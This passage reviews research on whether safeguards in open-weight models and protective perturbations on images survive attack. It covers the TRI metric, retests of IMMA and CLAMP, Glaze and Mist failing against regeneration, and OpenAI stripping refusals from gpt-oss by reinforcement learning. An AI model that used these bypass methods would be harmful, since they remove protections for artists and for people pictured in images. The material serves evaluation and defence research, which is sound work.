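A test that checks a model only before and after fine-tuning misses how long the protection lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure it every 100 steps over a run of 500. Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and add up the products over the run, which gives the tamper resistance integral (TRI). Divided by the length of the run T, as their published scores appear to be, it is

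$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times \text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, but their safety drops from 0.75 to 0.3, at step 50 in one model and step 400 in the other. Both finish with a product of 0.18, but their TRIs are about 0.21 and 0.40. Multiplying safety by capability at each point also stops a model from getting a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another.

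The model protected with TAR scored lowest of the 11, at 0.145. Over the run, its safety averaged 0.917 but its capability only 0.144. Both figures look odd, because guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy and so a safety of 0.75. A model that gets 92% wrong is probably failing to give valid answers much of the time, which would fit the formatting problem in TamperBench. TAR's developers measured over 50% accuracy on general subjects by scoring the probabilities of the answer letters, a method that format hardly affects. TamperTest therefore probably overstates both the model's safety and its loss of capability.

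The other differences are too small to rank the defences. A Llama 3 model protected by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training, scored 0.321, and an unprotected Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the number of examples the attacker used per step, the unprotected model's score shifted by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models. They also used a single learning rate, although Qi and colleagues had found that TAR's resistance depended on how the learning rate varied during the run.

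A small unprotected model from Microsoft had the highest score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data may have made it robust. But a model also scores higher on the TRI if it lacked biology knowledge to begin with, so the TRI works best for comparing a protected model with its unprotected version.

### Retesting immunized models

Li and colleagues retested the immunization methods IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and the condition-number method, as Qi and colleagues had done for RepNoise and TAR. They began with each method's original attack, then separately varied the fine-tuning data, the training settings and the model's starting parameters. One of the researchers had helped develop CLAMP, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

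The table gives the SGR for IMMA and CLAMP, averaged over the same five artists as before. A higher SGR means more protection.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Source of the training pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Pictures, captions and small pixel changes together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting parameters | 8.1 | 9.6 |

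Li and colleagues made the first change by using pictures from a newer version of Stable Diffusion than the one that had made the developer's practice pictures. They made the second by describing the artist's style in the captions without naming the artist. The attacker calculates the pixel changes from the released model to make training more effective, which is the opposite of what a protective perturbation does.

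With all three data changes, IMMA's SGR for the illustrator Kelly McKernan fell from 23.57 to −1.53, which suggests that no protection remained. A negative SGR means the immunized model learned the style better than the unprotected one, but the difference here was about the size of the random variation between runs.

Captions mattered so much to IMMA because its protection depended largely on the artist's name. Li and colleagues found that immunization amplified the protected artist's name in the cross-attention layers by a factor of 58 to 111, other artists' names by a factor of 11 to 15, and random features hardly at all. If the stranger in Ida's case wrote "scratchy ink drawing" in his captions instead of her name, he would avoid much of the protection without knowing about it.

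Changing the learning rate had the largest effect on average. With CLAMP, a different rate can move the weights out of the region where its bound holds. MIMA did even worse, with its average SGR over four groups of artists falling from 20.8 to −5.3 when the learning rate changed. After the change, its SGR was negative in every group.

Li and colleagues changed the starting parameters for fine-tuning by rescaling some of the released weights in a way that left the model's outputs the same. The protection was lost, so it must have depended on the particular weight values that produced those outputs.

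The SGR fell mainly because the protected models imitated the artists' styles more closely, not because the changes had spoiled the unprotected models. With the changed learning rate, average similarity to the styles rose by 0.100 for the IMMA models and 0.127 for the CLAMP models, while it fell by only 0.009 for the unprotected ones.

CLAMP still gave McKernan some protection, with an SGR of 31.92 after all the data changes, down from 37.18, and 23.76 after the change in learning rate. It is unclear why this artist was so much better protected than the others. As in IMMA's original tests, the reference pictures came from Stable Diffusion and not from the artists, so nobody knows how well any of these methods would work against a stranger who had Ida's real drawings.

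### Classifiers and language models

For image classifiers, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the protected network's features. The condition-number method initially gave only slight protection on two of its four datasets, with SGRs of about 5. When the attacker adjusted the training pictures to the protected network, the SGR fell below zero on two datasets, but on car photographs it fell only from 35.58 to 26.55. A different training algorithm cut it to 10.09 on the same photographs, which fits the theory, since the bound behind the method covers only plain gradient descent.

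The developer's data also affected the results. A company that wants to protect a model against a task may not have real examples of that task. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving the condition-number method synthetic images generated from the class names. On the car photographs, the SGR dropped from 35.58 to 6.45 under the same attack.

The researchers also tested CLAMP on three small language models. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the protected models answered between 0.6% and 4.8% of harmful requests. When the researchers used the released model to choose text to add to the requests in the fine-tuning data, the figure rose to between 60% and 82%. The new data had a similar effect on unprotected models, so it mainly made the attack stronger. With this data, CLAMP gave almost no advantage.

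One of the protected models had an SGR of about 80 before the change, but that score measured protection against a weak attack. After the same fine-tuning, its unprotected version answered only about 6% of harmful requests.

### A defender who expects the change

The company could include more variation when it immunizes the model. Li and colleagues tried this by giving IMMA five different captions for each artist. Against captions without the artist's name, the SGR averaged 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the original IMMA. But all five captions used for immunization contained the name, so they didn't include the kind of variation being tested. A company that used plain descriptions of the style instead might do better, but it would risk damaging the model's ability to produce, for instance, any ink drawing.

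The test for learning rates was more direct, because the defender prepared with exactly the rate that the attacker later used. IMMA's average SGR was 6.0 with this preparation, no better than the 6.8 without it. CLAMP's fell from 20.6 without preparation to 14.7 with it. Knowing one detail of the attack in advance evidently doesn't guarantee protection. Li and colleagues left more advanced defences for future work, so these experiments don't rule out a better one.

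Kuo, Smith and Yadav's *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) both found that safeguards in language models also weaken under changes that need no training.

### What a fair test needs

Manufacturers of safes face a similar problem, since no safe resists every burglar forever. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues want developers of protections to be equally specific about which changes to the model they have tested and which they leave out. Unlike the label "tamper-resistant", a claim such as "resists LoRA training on up to 1,000 examples of this kind" is one that others can check and a model's publisher can use.

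Within those limits, testers must make the attack as strong as a real attacker could. They need to repeat it with different random seeds, search over settings, design some attacks around the particular defence, and publish the worst result beside the average. Li and colleagues add that developers should list everything they kept fixed, such as the source of the pictures, the style of the captions and the starting parameters, then vary each one separately before combining them. Otherwise a protection can look general when it depends on a single detail.

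Developers should also measure lost ability against the original, unprotected model. TamperBench measures it against the protected model, which shows how much ability an attack destroys but doesn't show whether the released model is still worth having. Even a good search will miss some attacks. Casper and colleagues note that trying every combination would take too much computation and that nobody yet knows which ones are redundant.

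### Whether a higher cost is enough

Developers can reply that a protection doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they broke may still make attacks harder in some cases, and Casper and colleagues think the most any such method can do is make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

The costs measured so far are low. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed grows with model size. Most of these tests also leave out the cost of the attacker's data and expertise, each of which may cost more than the computing.

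How much an obstacle deters misuse also depends on how many people have to overcome it. If one person removes a language model's safeguards and uploads the result, everyone else can download it for free, so the obstacle has to deter the most determined person willing to share. Imitating Ida, however, requires training on her drawings in particular, and a small obstacle might deter a stranger who wants one book cover. But he also has last year's unprotected model on his hard drive. Once training the new model is more trouble than putting up with the old one, he will use the old one, and making the new model even harder to train gives Ida no further protection.

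## Independent tests of perturbed works

Altered weights usually protected less once a tester changed the training. Perturbed works have the same problem, and anyone who has the picture file can also process it before training. Light processing includes compression, resizing and blurring. Regeneration is a heavier form, in which an image model redraws the picture and replaces many of the original pixels with ones it generates.

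IMPRESS, the first purification method aimed at Glaze, appeared in 2023, and Glaze's developers disputed it the same year. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran its code and found that it had little effect except for famous historical artists, whose styles the model had already learned. They also objected that IMPRESS had been evaluated with automatic scores instead of human judgement.

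### Ten artists, three tools

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) met both objections. It appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and developers of newer protections now use its strongest purification method as a standard test.

The study covered five historical artists, including Albrecht Dürer and Edvard Munch, and five working artists whose styles Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not imitate from their names alone. The researchers protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth. They then fine-tuned the model on the protected pictures, either as they were or after one of four kinds of processing, and used it to generate pictures of ten subjects, such as a shoe or a castle in the jungle. The processing ranged from light changes to regenerating the picture, and the most successful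 kinds used only techniques that existed before the protections were released.

Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' limits. They hired raters online instead, and argued that ordinary people's opinions also matter because they are potential customers. In a pilot, the raters' answers were barely better than random, so they added a training session and control questions, and excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the controls wrong.

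Each rater saw some of the artist's real work next to two imitations. One came from a model trained on protected pictures and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. The rater said which had the higher quality and, ignoring quality, which better fitted the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, so for each artist and method

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{votes for the imitation from protected pictures}}{10\ \text{subjects}\times 5\ \text{raters}}\times 100$$

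A perfect protection would bring this rate close to zero, because raters would always prefer the imitation from unprotected pictures. At 50%, raters can't tell which imitation came from protected work, and the protection has achieved nothing. The imitation may still be poor at that rate, since raters in a separate check called imitations from unprotected pictures at least somewhat successful in only a little over 70% of cases.

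The table gives average success rates in per cent. "Regenerated" refers to the most effective of the four kinds of processing.

| Protection | Style, unprocessed | Style, regenerated | Quality, unprocessed | Quality, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 21.8 | 44.0 | 11.6 | 45.0 |
| Glaze | 30.8 | 41.6 | 22.2 | 39.4 |
| Mist | 19.4 | 44.2 | 9.0 | 42.8 |

Regeneration removed most of the protection, though a little seems to have remained, since every average is still five to eleven points below 50%. Hönig and colleagues also counted the best of the four processed versions for each subject, because a forger can try them all. This raised every tool's average above 50%, to as much as 62% for quality with Mist. The comparison favours the forger, who gets four attempts against one, and luck alone would raise the figure when raters choose the best version. But someone who needs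 a single book cover would also make several and keep the best.

Regenerating a picture took under four minutes on one graphics card, so Ida's 20 drawings would take a little over an hour.

Famous artists were no easier to imitate than others. After regeneration, the success rate averaged 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the working ones, which answers the first objection to IMPRESS. Rates varied much more between individual artists. With Glaze and regeneration, the rate for style ranged from 30% for one working artist to 58% for another. The model also imitated the artist with the lowest rate poorly from unprotected pictures, so the perturbation may explain little of that low rate.

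Artists have no easy way to find out which group they belong to, and *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* is an attempt to provide one.

The method in this 2026 paper predicts how well each of 54 protection recipes would work on a particular picture. Its main experiments leave out purification, so the predictions mostly apply to an imitator who trains on the protected file without altering it first.

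### Why Glaze's own ratings were higher

Glaze did worse than its developers had reported, even when nobody processed the pictures. In the developers' study, imitation succeeded about 6% of the time from protected art and failed about 4% of the time from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues point out that imitations from protected art should therefore win at most about 10% of comparisons with imitations from unprotected art, since one can win only if it succeeded or the other failed. Imitations from protected art in fact won 30.8% of comparisons on style and 22.2% on quality.

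The two studies used different judges and questions, so the 10% is only a rough guide. They also trained their models differently. Hönig and colleagues used a popular public fine-tuning program that they had not designed to defeat protections. When they obtained the Glaze developers' own program, they found that it trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1, and that it produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. In their example pictures, Glaze worked well against its developers' program but much less well against the public one, and Ida can't choose which one the stranger uses.

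### The reply from Glaze's developers

Hönig and colleagues showed their results to the developers before publishing them. In a note on the project's website, Glaze's developers confirmed that regeneration had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, which they had released after the user study ended. Hönig and colleagues had tested version 2.0 and a new version of Mist on one illustrator's work. Both changed the pictures more visibly without protecting them better against regeneration.

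Glaze's developers objected that regeneration removes part of the artist's work along with the perturbation, especially in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures. Hönig and colleagues had tested for such damage by regenerating unprotected originals. Raters preferred the regenerated version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. That test used only two works by each of six artists, so it can't rule out damage to particular kinds of art. After receiving Hönig and colleagues' code, the developers acknowledged that it produced better pictures than their own version of the attack.

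Glaze's developers responded with Glaze 2.1, which they describe as stronger against regeneration, with results that vary by artist. Smooth pictures with flat colours remain the most vulnerable. The developers also planned a larger update, but the *glaze-app* entry in Homebrew, a software index for Macs, still lists 2.1 as the current version.

The deeper disagreement is whether an imperfect tool is worth having. Glaze's developers compare it to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and say artists know they will have to update their protection. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will publish work they would otherwise have kept back. The comparison is only partly convincing, because updating Glaze doesn't protect copies saved earlier. But an artist who has to post her work to get commissions may lose little by protecting it,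 if she knows how weak the protection is.

Glaze's developers warn on their website that the tool does little to protect styles that models have already learned. They also say that compression, smoothing and added noise don't break it. Hönig and colleagues' results for the older version are fairly consistent with the claim about noise, since adding it raised the success rate for style only from 30.8% to 35.4%. LightShed, a later method, exposed significant weaknesses in both Glaze and Nightshade, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

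### Why scores and people can disagree

Hönig and colleagues relied only on human judges because they considered automatic measures of style unreliable. For example, two ink drawings of a boat may have similar CLIP features because they show the same thing in the same medium, even if an artist could easily tell that different people drew them.

The choice of score can also change how large an effect looks. In the comparison of protections in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, PDM lowered the similarity of the same generated pictures to an artist's work by 59% on a measure built for style, but by only 15% on CLIP, from 0.774 to 0.658.

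An imitation can also score differently on quality and resemblance. In Hönig and colleagues' study, imitations made from protected pictures that had not been processed scored about nine or ten points higher on style than on quality. Raters could see that a picture was flawed and still recognise the artist in it. A score that combines quality and style might count that picture as a success for the protection, even if Ida would not see it that way.

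Scores for faces have a similar problem. A face recogniser may largely ignore stripes or blotches that make the picture obviously fake to a viewer. Someone making a fake also needs only one good likeness, and a low average score can hide a few of these among many failures.

### Ordinary filters and photographs of faces

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tested Anti-DreamBooth and three related protections for photographs of people. They gave the defender every advantage, including knowledge of the attacker's model and caption. They then fine-tuned with DreamBooth on the protected photographs, both unaltered and after smoothing them with ordinary filters or regenerating them.

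The table gives the similarity between the generated faces and the real person, counting only pictures in which a detector found a face. Unprotected photographs scored 0.69.

| Protection | Unprocessed | After ordinary filters | After regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

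The filters use no machine learning, yet by this measure they completely undid SimAC and DisDiff. For a second caption, SimAC had prevented the detector from finding a face in any picture, but after filtering the detector failed on only 13% of pictures, the same as with unprotected photographs. Anti-DreamBooth resisted the filters slightly better. Faces from photographs it protected became more recognisable after filtering, but their quality score was still about half that of faces from unprotected photographs.

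HF-ADB puts its changes in the fine detail of photographs, where its developers expected them to be harder to remove. Chen and colleagues found that the changes did tend to survive processing, but hardly protected the person even before it. Combining HF-ADB with SimAC gave good protection, but this failed once they regenerated the photographs.

All the figures in the table come from one person's photographs. The researchers report the same trend for other people and argue against averaging because scores vary so widely between them. That variation is a reason to show individual results, but an average over many people would still help readers judge how often the protections fail. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025), which tests existing methods with the same training and scoring process, also reports that performance depends on the task and the strength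 of the perturbation.

### Where purification stands in November 2026

The comparison in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* covers more people and includes the newest method. The method's developers processed the protected photographs of ten people in several ways and trained a LoRA on each set. As before, a lower face score means better protection.

| Processing before training | No protection | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
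|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Blurring | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.165 |
| Regeneration, first model | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Regeneration, second model | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

PhotoGuard had the strongest effect of the older methods tested on unprocessed photographs, but JPEG compression removed nearly all of it. MetaCloak kept more of its effect because its developers had optimised it under random changes to the picture, but that effect was weaker to begin with. PDM still lowered the face score by 71% after JPEG compression and by about half after WebP compression, which its developers had not used in training.

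Much of this resilience comes from the processed pictures included in PDM's training. A version trained without them scored 0.209 after JPEG compression and 0.362 after WebP compression. The resilience is an advance for people who post photographs on sites that compress them automatically. Artists gain less, because PDM lowered the style score for paintings by only 30% after JPEG compression, from 0.398 to 0.280.

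After regeneration with the first model, the kind that worked best for Hönig and colleagues, PDM's face score was 0.411, compared with 0.408 for unprotected photographs. For paintings, the scores were 0.400 and 0.402, respectively. With the second model, PDM's face score was 0.016 below the unprotected score, but that gap is too small to mean much with only ten people.

The developers ran these tests themselves, so an independent team might find PDM weaker against light processing. The result for regeneration is more convincing because it counts against their method. They suggest adding regeneration to PDM's training, but say it is still unknown whether the protection would then survive.

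### Aiming at the purifier

Some developers have tried to build protections that withstand regeneration. *StyleGuard* (2025) reports better resistance than earlier methods to regeneration, including the kind that Hönig and colleagues found most effective. But it acknowledges that its protection works less well against commercial enlargement software and LoRA.

AntiPure takes a different approach. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, considered it nearly impossible to make a delicate pattern pass through regeneration unchanged, because the process is random and its variations are much larger than the pattern. They chose instead to make the purifying model damage the picture:

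$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \lVert \mathrm{Pure}(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert_\infty$$

Pure is the purification process, x is the photograph and δ is the perturbation. If the purifier's output differs enough from the photograph, the stranger's model trains normally but learns from a flawed picture.

Purifiers are difficult to attack. The ones that Yang and colleagues studied work directly on pixels, so they have no separate encoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that perturbations disrupt most easily. Their weights also stay fixed, so a protected photograph can't corrupt them. Purification starts from a picture with only a little noise added, so the large shapes are already in place and only the detail can change.

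AntiPure therefore targets fine detail. One part of its objective strengthens fine patterns in the purifier's predicted image. Another makes the purifier's predictions similar at different time steps, which makes it worse at estimating how much noise to remove.

The gains were modest. After purification and DreamBooth training on one collection of faces, similarity to the real person was 0.611 with AntiPure and 0.642 with Anti-DreamBooth, the best of the four older methods. On a second collection, the figures were 0.548 and 0.594. Unprotected photographs from the first collection scored 0.694 without purification. The main comparison doesn't include purified unprotected photographs, so some of the drop from 0.694 to 0.611 may come from purification itself.

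Repeated purification gradually weakened Anti-DreamBooth but, to the researchers' surprise, strengthened AntiPure. Yang and colleagues say that AntiPure can't fully hide who a person is, and that its purpose is to leave flaws that help people recognise the picture as fake. Such flaws could spoil a book cover, but they offer much less to someone whose face appears in pornography. The method also assumes full access to the purifying model, so a defender has to guess which model the stranger will use for purification as well as which one he will train.

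### Moving to a newer model

Someone who trains a model that the perturbation doesn't affect may not need to clean the pictures. PDM's developers tested this by computing perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then training two later models on the perturbed photographs without cleaning them. With version 2.1, PDM's face score was 0.076, almost the same as the 0.070 with version 1.5. The older methods also kept most of their effect. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, which probably explains much of this.

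Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) has a different image encoder, text encoders and main network from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Unprotected photographs had a face score of 0.662 on SDXL, and those protected with the five older methods in the test scored between 0.685 and 0.701, so those methods gave no protection. Photographs protected with PDM scored 0.461, which is still 30% lower than unprotected ones. But SDXL produces closer likenesses in general, and PDM-protected photographs scored higher on it than unprotected photographs did on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.406).

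*Location Matters* reports a similar weakening. With SDXL, the detector found no face in 69% of pictures, so most attempts failed. In the other 31%, similarity to the person averaged 0.56, compared with 0.07 on the model used to compute the perturbation. Those faces were fairly close on average, which fits poorly with the developers' statement that no run faithfully reproduced the person.

SDXL dates from 2023, and newer generators differ even more from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In what they describe as a preliminary study, Xu and colleagues tried their perturbations on Stable Diffusion 3, whose main network has a different design, and saw some damage to both faces and artistic structure. PDM's developers tested purification and the change of model separately, so their results don't show how much protection remains when a website compresses a photograph and a stranger then trains SDXL on it.

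## Observations of models and images after release

In a laboratory test, the researcher knows which model or picture is protected and can watch the training fail. Outside the laboratory, people train models on their own computers, and outsiders see only what someone later publishes, such as a model on a sharing site or a picture on a forum. These published models and pictures leave little doubt that harmful fine-tuning is common, but they are poor evidence of whether either kind of protection has reduced it.

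### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues took most of their count from Civitai, a site where people share image models. They collected every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four-fifths were LoRAs, and 97 of the 100 most downloaded depicted a woman. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975.

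Counting by tag misses untagged and privately shared models, and it doesn't show how people used the models. About 15% carried the tag "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a stronger image model with open weights. Hawkins and colleagues labelled Flux LoRAs by hand, leaving out those with few downloads, and found that 44% of the ones from December depicted real people. Flux had been out for four months by then, so a protection added in a later version would have come too late.

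A newer count, by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) in *Monet*, is smaller. They searched eight sharing sites using 99 keywords drawn from the sites' rules and had GPT-5 classify the results. Up to May 2026, they found 23,947 image models whose listings advertised something the sites prohibit or restrict. Only 935 of these were for depicting real people.

The two studies counted models differently, so the lower total doesn't mean that such models have nearly disappeared. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag, while a keyword search finds only listings that contain the search terms. Civitai also removed its models of real people in May 2025, between the two studies. The totals don't show how much of the difference comes from the removal and how much from the method.

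The larger figure of 23,947 counts versions and copies of a model separately, and "harmful" means anything the sites' rules cover. More than a third of the models were labelled as infringing intellectual property, a category that includes models of cartoon characters. The study had no separate category for imitating an artist's style, so it doesn't show how many illustrators are in Ida's position. It did find a group of 668 linked models whose makers took commissions. These makers listed prices for 649 characters and art styles and displayed 914 finished orders. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) also found that most paid requests on Civitai were for LoRAs, which a buyer can reuse and pass on.

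Listings often contain too little information to classify a model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 LoRAs on one large platform and found detailed training information for fewer than a quarter. A model of a private person uploaded under a neutral name would probably not appear in any of the counts above.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 864 of the 1,451 models linked on 4chan and described by their publishers as sexual were LoRAs of specific people. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed the text of 282,154 posts on the same forum from June to November 2025. The guides that users shared linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women. One user claimed to have made a LoRA of every girl they knew. If that is true, those models may never have been on a public site.

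### Child sexual abuse images

Unlike most researchers, the IWF's analysts have legal permission to view and assess abuse material. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF has since announced that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

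IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that these figures depend on what analysts look for and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much exists. But a rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is far too large to dismiss as a change in searching. The same page notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025.

The clearest evidence on fine-tuning comes from a single dark-web forum that the analysts examined in December 2025. It offered 202 models, including some trained to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims, child actors and other children in the public eye. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. But the IWF's totals count images and videos, and it is rarely possible to tell from an image whether its maker fine-tuned a model or only prompted one.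 The totals therefore can't be used to estimate what share of this material a weight-level protection might have prevented.

Data-level protection can do little for the known victims, because offenders already have photographs of them. At most, it could protect new pictures of other children, if whoever posts them applies it first.

### Language models without refusals

Casper and colleagues report thousands of language models tuned to disable safeguards. This figure roughly indicates supply, but it doesn't show how many people use these models or for what. Some may use them to write violent fiction or test a company's security, so the number of models doesn't measure harmful use. Casper and colleagues also report more than three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, but download figures don't show whether users altered the model.

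Published software gives limited evidence of actual use. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used image models from their collection, and judged that 15 were designed for harmful services. One was a sexual role-play program that combined a Qwen language model stripped of its refusals with an image model made for sexual pictures. Its characters included one described as a 17-year-old girl. The researchers read the program's files but didn't report what it had produced for users, so the case doesn't show how much harm followed.

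### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI expected that people might strip the refusals from gpt-oss, so its researchers did this themselves before the two models were released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not enough money to train a comparable model from scratch.

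Researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

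The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". Under OpenAI's safety rules, a "High" capability is one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models were about equal on average. On the same tests, gpt-oss was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Training on the hacking puzzles made little difference, and the model stayed behind o3. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising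 approaches, which a few hundred more puzzles did not fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that the company asked. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level even with the company's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release.

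Testing gpt-oss after fine-tuning it is a much more serious check than seeing whether the released model refuses harmful requests. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the three rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. They also had fairly little specialist data and used simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

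Relying on the second question also allows small increases in capability to add up. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the best open one, ten releases that each add three points raise capability by 30 points, although no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

OpenAI measured what an attacker could gain by fine-tuning gpt-oss, judged the gain acceptable and published the weights. These steps did not make the model harder to fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues say that continuing to release models safely will probably require new methods, and cite TAR and self-destructing models as examples of work on preventing harmful tuning.

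Practice had been uneven before then. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had recently published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. In 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* stated that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Z.AI, which publishes such models, helped write the framework, so it reflects the company's view. The framework recommends stricter triggers for testing before release, since the developer can't monitor or restrict the model afterwards, but it doesn't report tests on a particular model.

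### Protected pictures in circulation

Glaze was downloaded 740,000 times in its first few months, which shows that many people wanted protection. The number of protected pictures is unclear from this figure, because one artist may download several versions while another may try the program once and find it too slow. Most artists in the developers' survey said they were willing to post protected pictures, but this is weaker evidence of use than finding many such pictures in their portfolios. The respondents had also agreed to take part in a study of the tool, so they may not be typical of artists in general.

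Downloads are an even worse measure of Nightshade's effect, which depends on how many altered pictures of the same subject end up in one company's training set. A thousand users who each alter a picture of a different subject may have less effect than a hundred who all alter pictures of dogs.

The best real-world evidence that protection works would be a model that had failed to learn from protected works in its training set. Outsiders can rarely look for this, because uploaders seldom disclose their data. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 26 of the 23,947 models named their training datasets in the designated field.

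Some uploaders reveal the sources of their training images in the model description. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of particular online content creators that their makers said were trained on pictures from those creators' social media accounts. A data-level protection could have covered these pictures. The models' existence shows that nothing stopped the training, but not whether the pictures were unprotected, the makers removed the protection first, or the perturbation didn't work.

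### When a site removes a model

Hosting sites can remove models that break their rules, and what happens afterwards is easier to observe than the training. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, copies of many of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules of its own. These copies account for nearly half of all the listings that Wang and colleagues dated to that month. Most of this activity was copying, although Wang and colleagues call it a migration. Uploaders hardly left Civitai, where the number of new models in the collection went from 451 in April to 446 in May.

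By May 2026, the archive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed, or 12% of the 8,318 it contributed to the collection. This percentage is not the survival rate of removed models, which can't be calculated without knowing how many models Civitai had removed in total, including those that nobody copied.

About a quarter of the archive's listings pointed to files on Hugging Face, a much larger and more conventional host, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. Most of the folders had no useful description, which makes them harder to report. Hugging Face could presumably delete many of these copies at once if it identified them, but it couldn't delete copies on people's own computers. IWF notes that LoRA files are often very hard to eliminate because they are small and work offline.

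Removal may also push activity elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues saw mentions of models and related tools on 4chan rise in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai removed its models of real people, and suggest that the sharing may have moved there. Their data begin in June, after the removal, so they can't compare this activity with the level before it. A post from July is more direct evidence. The user wrote that people had had to make new, private models since the ban, and complained of finding none for two particular celebrities. One post is weak evidence about the whole community, but it is consistent with the idea that removal makes some sharing private and some models harder to get.

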